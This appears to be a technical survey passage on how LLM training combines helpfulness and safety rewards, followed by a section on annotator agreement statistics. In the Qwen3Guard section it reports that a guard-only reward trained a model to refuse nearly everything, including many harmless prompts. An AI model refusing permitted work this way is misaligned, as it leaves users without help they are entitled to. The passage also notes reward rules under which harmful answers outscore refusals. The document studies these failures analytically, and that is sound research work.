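Say a user asks for technical help that could serve either a legitimate security test or a break-in. The assistant can refuse and suggest legitimate alternatives, explain the subject in general terms, or give complete working instructions. The first two columns of numbers are invented grades from 0 to 1, and the others combine them:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum, helpfulness doubled | Product | Threshold |
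|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Partial safe answer | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Full harmful answer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the threshold rule, the reward is the helpfulness grade unless safety falls below 0.15, in which case the safety grade replaces it.

The plain sum ranks the refusal first and the harmful answer last. Doubling the weight of helpfulness reverses the whole order. The product and the threshold rule both rank the partial answer first and the harmful answer last.

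Adding the grades lets a high one make up for a low one. With these grades, the harmful answer gets a higher reward than the refusal once helpfulness counts more than 1.67 times as much as safety. The six-category reward table also adds its grades, so a plain refusal and a useful harmful answer get the same reward. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a reward with a similar risk. On sensitive prompts, a response gets up to 0.5 for being safe and 1.0 for complying. If the training code adds the two, an unsafe answer that complies gets 1.0 and a safe refusal gets 0.5.

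Multiplying the two grades gives any response with a safety grade of zero a reward of zero, however helpful it is. A middle safety grade gives much less protection. If graders consider the full answer borderline and give it 0.5 for safety, its reward is 0.5, which is higher than that of both alternatives. The number assigned to "borderline" can therefore decide which response training favours. Multiplication also gives a bare refusal with a helpfulness grade of zero the same reward as a harmful answer with a safety grade of zero, so training does not favour the refusal.

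The threshold rule comes from *Llama 2* (2023), which also used the safety score alone on prompts its developers had tagged as likely to draw unsafe responses. On a tagged prompt, the three responses would score 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and a bare refusal would score as high as one that offers alternatives.

On other prompts, the rule depends on how well the threshold detects harm. In Meta's tests, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would earn their full helpfulness score. Even when the threshold catches a harmful response, the rule can reward it more than a safe one. For example, a harmful answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05 earns 0.05.

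### Adding scores so that they multiply

The product makes sense for grades between 0 and 1, but not for Bradley–Terry scores, which have no natural zero. Two terrible scores of −3 would even multiply to 9. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, offer a way around this. For each quality, they choose a reference response that is good enough, and calculate the probability that the new response would beat it. The combined reward is the sum of the logarithms:

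$$u = \log\sigma(r_{\text{help}} - r_{\text{help}}^{\text{ref}}) + \log\sigma(r_{\text{harmless}} - r_{\text{harmless}}^{\text{ref}})$$

Adding the logarithms of the two probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for any given response, the sum is the log-probability that the response is both helpful and harmless.

In their example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each quality. Another beats it 45% of the time on the first quality and 99% on the second. The first response has a score gap of 2.20 on each quality, and the second has gaps of −0.20 and 4.60, so both have a raw total of about 4.39. Multiplying each response's two probabilities gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second. With $\lambda = 1$, training on the raw total leaves the odds between the responses unchanged, while training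 on the transformed reward shifts the odds toward the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

The transformation also reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's odds by 10 under the raw scores but by only 1.01 under the transformed ones, so an assistant gains little by becoming even more cautious.

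Wang and colleagues trained separate preference models on the two halves of Anthropic's 2022 data and used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. By this measure, the sum of transformed rewards did better than the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards. The measure favours a rule designed to achieve both goals, but most developers also want both. Developers still have to decide how to weight the two goals, because if they lower the reference for harmlessness, responses reach it sooner and training concentrates on helpfulness.

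*FACES* (2026), a study of emotional-support dialogue, compared similar rules without training an assistant on them. The researchers ranked 1,829 candidate responses under each rule and examined the top quarter. With a linear sum, 2.4% of the top quarter were critical failures. There were none with a geometric mean (a root of the product), a rule based on the largest shortfall, or a gate.

Information from two grades can also be lost after they are combined. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If the responses have totals of 0 and 1, the normalized values are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the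 same values. A response that is both safe and helpful is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that is only safe, if the other response in the group is neither.

They solve this by normalizing each reward separately before adding them, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. They tested the method on tool use, mathematics and programming, so its benefit for safety training is unproven. They found that weighting the rewards could fail when one goal was much easier than the other, because the model optimized the easy one anyway. Giving the easy reward only when the harder one had passed a threshold worked better. In safety training, the easy goal is usually safety, since an assistant can reach it by refusing.

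### Qwen's guard-only and hybrid rewards

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how far this can go. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using its own guard model as the judge. The first reward considered only safety. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $t$ and final answer $y$:

$$r_{\text{guard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \text{ and } y \text{ are both safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

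The second, the hybrid reward, used a helpfulness score $W$ from another preference model:

$$r_{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, W) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, W) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hybrid reward is a threshold rule with fixed caps. An unsafe response can't earn more than −10 and a refusal can't earn more than −5, however helpful the preference model considers them. These were the results, in per cent, when the model answered without reasoning first:

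| Training | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Wins on Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

With the guard-only reward, the model learned to refuse almost everything. Nothing in its training discouraged this, because all the training prompts were harmful and a refusal always counted as safe.

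The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all of them, an assistant that refused every harmful prompt and no harmless one would score 90.5%. At 96.6%, the model refused all but about 75 prompts, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones. Refusing that many harmless prompts is clearly a failure, but the figure alone makes the correct refusals of harmful prompts look like mistakes too.

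The hybrid reward's 5.3% refusal rate amounts to about 117 refusals, so the model gave nearly all of the 2,000 harmful prompts some other kind of answer. WildGuard classified 1.9% of the responses as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. The two judges' results were almost the same for the guard-only model, presumably because refusals are easy to classify. Compared with that model, the hybrid one was about 2 percentage points less safe according to WildGuard and 13 points less safe according to Qwen3-235B.

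The team introduced the refusal penalty and the helpfulness score together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They may also have stopped penalizing controversial responses, since only unsafe ones appear in the hybrid formula. Some other abilities also declined. In the mode where the model reasons first, its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9 to 51.2 with the hybrid reward.

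A safety-only reward doesn't always lead to this result. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) studies assistants whose responses pass through a safety filter. Its reward is highest when the guard model is confident that a response is either safe or unsafe, since the filter will catch clearly unsafe responses. The smallest assistant ended up refusing nearly everything, but this guard-only reward did better than the alternatives for the intermediate models.

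### Different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Qwen's penalty applies to every refusal, including a correct refusal of a dangerous request. That pushes the assistant towards safe partial answers, but a few requests have no safe answer. Other developers make the reward depend on the prompt. In *AlphaAlign* (2025), a refusal is rewarded on a malicious prompt but not on a harmless one. Helpfulness counts only on harmless prompts, and only for above-average answers. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) puts safety first on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, it uses the response's lowest score, so a very safe but useless answer gets only its low usefulness score.

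These rules need a label on every prompt. That works well for clear cases, but the security request at the start of this section would be hard to label, and the reward would change completely with the label.

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts can have the same effect as weighting the grades. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training that used five harmful tasks for each harmless one, with a judge that scored both kinds. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later training stage raised compliance by 9.9%, recovering most of the loss, but lowered refusals by 4.4%, about half the earlier gain. The developers didn't compare different mixes, so the 5-to-1 ratio is only a likely cause of the initial changes.

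### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI's older safety training taught models to comply or refuse based mainly on the user's apparent intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show why this was brittle, using two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request but flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

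Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the response instead. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where both grades run from 0 to 1. The safety grade $s$ is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline violations of low severity. The helpfulness grade $h$ can be high for either of two reasons. A response may do what the user asked, or it may serve the user's underlying goals and wellbeing through a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives.

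This second way to get a high grade largely fixes the problem that multiplying the grades creates for refusals. A bare refusal still gets almost no reward, but a good refusal can get a substantial one, so training encourages the assistant to write one when a direct answer would be unsafe.

To evaluate the results, the researchers used three scales with four levels each. Reasoning models applied the first two, and people applied the third:

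| Scale | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 1–4 | No value, such as a bare refusal, or off topic | No direct help, but safety education or advice on wellbeing | Part of an answer, or concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal | A full, detailed answer |
| Severity of harm | Negligible: minor at worst, or extremely unlikely | Low: moderate at worst, and unlikely | Moderate: moderate at worst, with a real chance of happening | High: severe at worst, or a high chance of moderate or severe harm |
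| Human safety rating, 0–3 | Unsafe | Borderline unsafe | Borderline safe | Safe |

The helpfulness scale puts a refusal with concrete alternatives and a partial answer on the same level. If we convert its four levels to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, both responses get 0.67 for helpfulness. With the safety grades from the earlier example, the refusal then earns 0.67 and the partial answer 0.53, which reverses their order under the product rule. (This is an illustration, since the 1–4 scale was for evaluation and the training grades were continuous.)

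The severity scale combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. Read literally, the scale oddly skips two levels for catastrophic harms, which count as negligible if they are extremely unlikely but as high if they are merely unlikely.

### Results of the controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. They tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each prompt.

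AI graders rated the safe-completion model safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. They rated its safe responses slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point more helpful on malicious prompts, on a 1–4 scale. Some of that last gain was almost guaranteed, because a bare refusal gets the lowest grade on the scale and the training rewarded the model for offering something better.

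The human evaluation is a more independent check. Reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. For the safety figures, the researchers counted ratings of 2 and 3 as safe:

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Average safety rating (0–3) | 2.51 | 2.57 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

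The remaining 17% of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. The gain in safety is small but statistically significant, and the gain in helpfulness is large. The overall share of unsafe responses fell by less than a quarter, from 13% to 10%, but the share that reviewers rated plainly unsafe, which only the four-level scale measures separately, fell by a third.

The severity grades support the same conclusion. For each kind of prompt, a smaller share of the safe-completion model's unsafe responses was graded moderate or high in severity, and a larger share was graded low or negligible. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured severity as a share of all responses, which suggests that the model had fewer serious failures, not just more mild ones.

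The clearest severity figures come from two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, tested on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Of o3's unsafe responses, 42.7% were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the training method. In the controlled pair of models, safe-completions raised helpfulness on these prompts by about half a point and left safety unchanged.

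Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the graded reward, because safe-completion training was a package of three changes:

- **Grading.** The reward multiplied a graded safety score by helpfulness, where the older method rewarded correct refusals.
- **Written policy.** The policy on illicit behaviour used to ask whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. It now asks whether the response would make harm materially easier, and allows general overviews that the old policy ruled out.
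- **Response types.** In the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, the model learned to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal with alternatives, instead of only complying or refusing.

Any of the three could have made the model more helpful. A model trained with a binary safety grade might also have learned to give general overviews, once the policy allowed them and it had seen examples. Rounding $s$ to 0 or 1 and changing nothing else would show what the intermediate grades contribute, but the researchers didn't report such a test.

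### The same judge with a graded or a binary reward

In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (November 2026), Lee, Moon and colleagues ran a similar test using a commercial safety judge that returns the probability $p$ that a response is harmful. In one condition, the reward on harmful prompts was $1-p$. In the other, it was 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Both conditions used the same judge, prompts and algorithm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B twice under each condition and measured how often it gave harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The original model did so 28.7% of the time.

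| Training step | Binary reward, two runs | Probability reward, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.7%, 18.3% | 16.3%, 3.3% |
| 200 | 23.0%, 7.0% | 3.7%, 1.3% |
| 300 | 16.3%, 16.7% | 4.0%, 15.3% |

The probability reward did better at all three steps in both pairs of runs. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the runs varied a lot and one pair finished almost equal.

The likely reason is that the binary reward often gave the algorithm nothing to learn from. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, here eight. If the judge rates all eight as more likely harmless than harmful, each earns a binary reward of 1 and the group has no effect. The probability reward can still differ between a response with $p = 0.05$ and one with $p = 0.40$. With the binary reward, 92% of groups had no effect, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability reward.

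The binary reward also led to more harmful responses that the judge missed. The researchers used a second guard model to look for harmful responses that the judge had confidently passed. During training, the share of responses it flagged rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one binary run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other, but fell in both runs with the probability reward. The direction of these changes is more reliable than the percentages, since people who checked a sample from other probability-reward runs considered only a small part of the flagged responses harmful.

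This is good evidence that a continuous safety reward can work better than a binary one from the same judge. It is weaker evidence for labels such as "borderline" and "severe", because the judge's probabilities reflect its uncertainty rather than the severity of the harm. Lee and colleagues didn't test rewards with three or five levels, and they ran the binary condition on only one model.

Some separate evidence supports severity labels, but it concerns preference models rather than the assistants trained on them. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training data ordered by severity accounted for most of the improvement in ranking responses by severity. The test pairs came largely from the same procedure as the training pairs, which makes the task easier.

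The probability reward made the models less helpful. In comparisons judged by another language model, the trained Llama model won 23% and 34% of the time against the original. The researchers then added a helpfulness grade from 0 to 4, scaled to a maximum of 1, on ordinary and harmless prompts only. The win rates rose to 59% and 53%, and harmful answers on HarmBench fell to 1.7% and 3.3%. With Qwen2.5 7B, the same addition raised the win rates from 17% and 20% to 44% and 47%, which still left the model slightly less helpful than the original.

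### Training on each grade separately

Developers can avoid writing a combined reward by training on one goal and then the other, but the order then implicitly affects how much each goal counts. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested both orders. Most of the effect of safety training survived later helpfulness training. In the reverse order, safety training removed nearly all of the effect of the earlier helpfulness training, and the final model resembled one trained on safety alone.

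Another approach trains separate models and combines them afterwards. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained one model on helpfulness comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness. They made a harmlessness vector the same way, then multiplied each vector by a weight and added both to a base model. Someone still has to choose the weights but can change them in seconds without retraining.

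With Llama 3.1 8B as the model and GPT-4o as the judge, this method scored 6.09 for helpfulness and 8.04 for harmlessness, compared with 5.94 and 8.44 for Safe RLHF. Liang and colleagues also applied a version of the threshold rule to comparisons, marking the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe and the more harmless one otherwise. That rule scored lower than both methods, at 5.60 and 6.53. It was tested with direct preference optimization, while Safe RLHF used reinforcement learning, so the gap between the rule and Safe RLHF may be due as much to the training method as to the rule.

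## Measuring agreement between annotators

Every loss and reward described so far depends on labels, and a second annotator might have labelled the same responses differently. Researchers usually summarize how often annotators disagree in a single number. That number depends on the annotators, but also on the formula, the number of levels and how common each label is.

Suppose two annotators, Ruth and Omar, each grade the same 100 responses:

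| | Omar: helpful | Omar: neutral | Omar: unhelpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: helpful | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Ruth: neutral | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Ruth: unhelpful | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 |

They disagree on 30 responses, always by one level.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of responses to which both annotators gave the same label. Here it is (40 + 20 + 10)/100, or 70%.

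Some matches would occur even if neither of them read the responses. Ruth and Omar each call half the responses helpful, so if they handed out their usual labels at random, both would say "helpful" 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. They would both say "neutral" 12.25% of the time and "unhelpful" 2.25%, for a total of 39.5%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the annotators got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

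$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_{c} p_{1c}\, p_{2c}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, $p_e$ is chance agreement, and $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of responses to which each annotator gave label $c$. For Ruth and Omar, kappa is (0.70 − 0.395)/(1 − 0.395), or 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

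Kappa can be higher when two annotators have different standards, because the formula uses each annotator's own label frequencies. For example, two annotators might agree on 60 of 100 yes-or-no labels. If one says "yes" 60 times and the other 70 times, kappa is 0.13. If the other says "yes" only 30 times, kappa rises to 0.26, since the two would agree less often by chance.

### Counting the size of a disagreement

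Cohen's kappa treats "helpful" against "neutral" as just as bad as "helpful" against "unhelpful". Quadratic-weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its distance in levels:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of responses that one annotator put in level $i$ and the other in level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected there by chance. Ruth and Omar are one level apart on 30% of responses and never two levels apart, so the top of the fraction is 0.30. By chance they would be one level apart 45.5% of the time and two levels apart 15% of the time, so the bottom is 0.455 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.055. Quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.30/1.055, or 0.72.

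This is the right kind of statistic for ordinal labels, but squaring the distances treats the levels as evenly spaced and a two-level disagreement as four times as bad as a one-level disagreement. If disagreements are weighted by unsquared distance instead, the same table gives 0.60.

### More than two annotators

Large datasets rarely have the same two people label everything. Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number $n$ of labels per response, even if different people supply them. It first calculates the share of pairs of annotators who agree on each response:

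$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j} n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of annotators who gave response $i$ the label $j$. If two annotators call a response harmless and a third calls it harmful, one of the three pairs agrees and $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all responses takes the place of raw agreement in Cohen's formula. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared label frequencies, pooled over all annotators.

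Krippendorff's alpha also works when some responses have more labels than others. HelpSteer2-Preference, with three to five annotators per pair, is such a case. The formula compares disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two annotators' labels for the same response, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two labels in the dataset. Researchers choose how to measure distance. For nominal labels, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for interval labels, it is the squared difference. For ordinal labels, it depends on how many of the dataset's labels lie between the two levels, so researchers don't have to assume that the levels are evenly spaced.

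| Statistic | When it applies | Result for Ruth and Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any labels, as a first look | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators, unordered labels | 0.50 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two annotators, ordered levels | 0.72 |
| Fleiss' kappa | A fixed number of labels per response, unordered | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, gaps allowed | 0.51 nominal, 0.69 ordinal, 0.72 interval |

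*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, describes nominal alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything. Strictly, the two are close only if both annotators use each label at similar rates. Alpha pools their label frequencies, so it doesn't give them a higher score for having different standards. For the pair above who said "yes" 60 and 30 times, alpha is 0.20 and Cohen's kappa is 0.26.

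The choice of statistic makes a similar difference in real data. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings with Claude 2.1's on a three-level scale. Raw agreement was 79%, Cohen's kappa was 0.41, nominal alpha was 0.42 and ordinal alpha was 0.60.

That makes fixed standards for "good" agreement hard to defend. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that people generally consider a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. Ruth and Omar would fail that test with Cohen's kappa and pass it with the quadratic-weighted version. James points out that none of the usual cut-offs is universally accepted.

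### What merging levels does to the figures

Suppose a developer wants binary labels and merges the neutral level with one of its neighbours. Ruth and Omar don't change a single judgement.

| Scheme | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful / neutral / unhelpful | 70% | 39.5% | 0.50 |
| Neutral merged with unhelpful | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Neutral merged with helpful | 90% | 74.5% | 0.61 |

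Both mergers increase the measured agreement between annotators. Merging neutral with helpful gives much higher raw agreement than the other merger, but nearly all of that advantage disappears in kappa, which corrects for chance. The merged level holds 85% of the labels, so two annotators would often match by chance.

Merging levels can also lower kappa. Suppose half of all responses are helpful, and annotators always recognize them but toss a coin between neutral and unhelpful for the rest. With three levels, kappa is 0.60. Merging helpful with neutral removes the distinction they drew reliably and leaves only the one they made by coin toss, so kappa falls to 0.33 even though raw agreement stays at 75%.

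Agreement scores depend on the number of levels in a labeling scheme, even when annotators are equally accurate. For example, two annotators might each choose the correct label 85% of the time and otherwise pick one of the wrong labels at random. If all labels are equally common, they agree on 74.5% of responses with two levels and 72.8% with five. Their kappa, however, rises from 0.49 to 0.66, because they are less likely to agree by chance with five levels.

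Agreement figures from schemes with different numbers of levels are not directly comparable. A fairer test would have the same annotators label the same responses under both schemes. Researchers could then merge the finer labels into the coarser ones and calculate the same agreement statistic for both sets. If agreement is higher for the merged labels than for those originally given on the coarse scale, the finer scale probably helped the annotators judge.

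### When one label is rare

Harmful responses are rare in many datasets, and this affects kappa even more than merging does. In both columns below, two annotators label 100 responses and agree on 92:

| | Harmful and harmless equally common | Both annotators call 94% harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 46 | 2 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Both say harmless | 46 | 90 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
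| Chance agreement | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

Researchers call this the kappa paradox, and they often treat the low figure as an artefact. They are partly right, because kappa can fall from 0.84 to 0.29 without either annotator becoming less accurate. Two annotators who are each correct about 96% of the time would produce the first column if half the responses were truly harmful, and the second if only 2% were.

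But the labels in the second column are less trustworthy. When one annotator calls a response harmful, the other agrees 92% of the time in the first column and only 33% in the second. A guard model trained on one annotator's harmful labels from the second column would learn from many false alarms, which raw agreement does not show.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative to kappa, AC1, for such cases. With two labels, it sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of responses that annotators call harmful. Chance agreement falls as harmful labels become rarer, and AC1 rises from 0.84 in the first column to 0.91 in the second. AC1 is more stable than kappa, but a developer who saw only the 0.91 would have no reason to suspect that the second annotator did not agree with two-thirds of the harmful labels.

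*BanTMedQA* (2026), a Bangla dataset of medical questions, is an extreme case. Two raters checked its contents, and each chose "agree" for 95% of the pairs they saw. Their raw agreement was 90.4%, their kappa was −0.011 and their AC1 was 0.894. The paper attributes the low kappa to the skewed labels and doesn't claim high chance-corrected agreement.

Each of the two raters objected to 5% of the pairs, but both objected to the same pair only about 0.2% of the time, which is roughly what chance would produce. One rater's objection therefore gave almost no information about whether the other would object. The dataset keeps only pairs that both raters endorsed. This rule is cautious, but if the objections were mostly noise, it removes pairs more or less at random.

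Kappa also stops being informative when an annotator uses only one label, because raw agreement then always equals chance agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, reports kappas of exactly 0 where one annotator always chose the dominant label. If Ruth calls every response harmless and Omar calls 99% harmless, both raw and chance agreement are 99%, so kappa is 0. It would also be 0 if Omar called only half the responses harmless.

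Weighted kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree but give nearly every item the same score. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI-extracted legal reasoning, raters gave identical scores for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart, but linear and quadratic-weighted kappa were both −0.11. Just 14 summaries could produce these figures if 11 got the top score from both raters and the other three each got it from only one. For the quality of the legal language, where scores varied more, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.74.

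When a label is rare, the full table of counts is probably the most useful thing to publish, since readers can calculate any of these statistics from it. Labelling extra responses that are likely to be harmful would also help, because two confirmed cases in 100 are too few to judge how well annotators recognize harm.

### AI judges on different safety criteria

The same problem affects AI graders, which can agree simply because they all give the same answer to everything. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models answer yes-or-no questions about responses from GPT-4o mini, including whether each response was safe, whether it refused and whether it explained its decision. Of the prompts, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people,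 and another 56 concerned violence, crime and other overt harms.

These are some of the English results, with raw agreement followed by Krippendorff's alpha:

| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.8%, −0.04 | 92.0%, 0.60 |
| Refusal | 99.8%, 0.40 | 95.5%, 0.90 |
| Explanation | 77.1%, 0.54 | 77.2%, 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4%, 0.19 | 53.8%, 0.03 |

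For regulated advice, the judges' raw agreement was almost as high on safety as on explanation, but alpha was −0.04 for safety and 0.54 for explanation. On refusal, raw agreement was higher for advice than for violence, but alpha for advice was less than half that for violence. GPT-4o mini hardly ever refused to give advice, so the judges could agree almost perfectly by answering "no" every time. It refused many of the violent requests, so to agree on those, the judges had to tell refusals from other responses.

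A negative alpha, like the one for safety, can arise even when judges answer consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly called them safe. In a simplified version, five judges call everything safe and a sixth calls everything unsafe. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges always agree, so raw agreement is 67%. Five-sixths of the pooled labels are "safe", so chance agreement is 72% and Fleiss' kappa is −0.20. Each judge in this example is consistent, and they disagree only about policy. Alpha alone can't distinguish this from careless labelling, but agreement figures for each pair of judges would show which judge differs from the rest.

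Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared each judge's verdicts on the same responses in six languages. GPT-4o mini, judging its own advice responses, gave them all the same safety verdict, so raw agreement was 100% and alpha was undefined. The researchers recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement, which seems right because neither figure alone would reveal such a case.

(Anyone who uses the study's results for other languages should check them first. The French and Farsi rows for regulated advice are identical in all 12 figures, so one is probably a copying error.)

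### Low kappa without the paradox

Skewed labels can also become too easy an excuse. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four AI judges label 2,400 answers to legal questions. The judges first decided whether the model had attempted an answer. They then graded the 1,139 attempts on whether the supplied legal texts supported them (faithfulness), whether they were correct and whether they were complete:

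| Label | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted an answer | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |

Kappa is half as high for faithfulness as for correctness because pairs of judges disagreed on faithfulness 15.7% of the time and on correctness only 5.8% of the time. The paper attributes the low kappa for faithfulness to the 86% of answers labelled "fully supported", which raises chance agreement. That skew can't explain the gap, because chance agreement is exactly the same for correctness.

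The number of levels may explain part of the difference in agreement. Faithfulness has four levels, from "fully supported" to "contradicted", while correctness has two. Fleiss' kappa gives a disagreement between "fully supported" and "partially supported" the same weight as one between "fully supported" and "contradicted". If most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, an ordinal alpha would be higher than kappa.

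Franzone and colleagues also tested whether the disagreements mattered for training. They turned the labels into comparisons between pairs of answers, choosing each winner by the first label on which the two answers differed. When they rebuilt these comparisons from the other judges' labels, 91.7% of the 1,220 pairs kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed.

This is a sensible test because it measures the labels that a preference model would be trained on. However, 957 of the pairs depend only on whether a model attempted an answer, and 99.8% of those kept the same winner. Of the other 263 pairs, only about 164 (62%) did. The training data is therefore very stable on when to answer, but much less stable on which of two attempted answers is better.

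### Kappa after filtering

Developers often remove disputed labels before training and then report agreement on what remains. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues calculated quadratic-weighted kappa for the strength of preference at three stages:

| Data | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All annotations | 0.489 |
| Three closest annotations per pair, without the 10% of pairs where even these were more than two points apart | 0.843 |
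| Also without pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

They conclude that the final figure suggests good reliability. But the annotators were the same people at every stage, and none of them changed a label. The procedure removes disagreements, so the remaining data will contain few of them whether or not the annotators were reliable. If four annotators give a pair −3, 1, 1 and 2, the procedure drops the −3 before the second calculation. If they give −3, −1, 2 and 3, it drops the whole pair.

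A thought experiment shows how strong this effect is. Imagine three annotators who never read the responses. For every pair they each roll a die, with one face for each option from −3 to 3 (zero isn't an option). Their kappa is 0. Now drop every pair where the three labels are more than two points apart. This removes 72% of the pairs, and kappa for the rest is 0.83. Dropping the pairs whose average rounds to zero raises it to 0.86. These are nearly the published figures, and they come from dice. (If −1 and 1 count as neighbouring levels rather than two points apart, the results are 0.76 and 0.77.)

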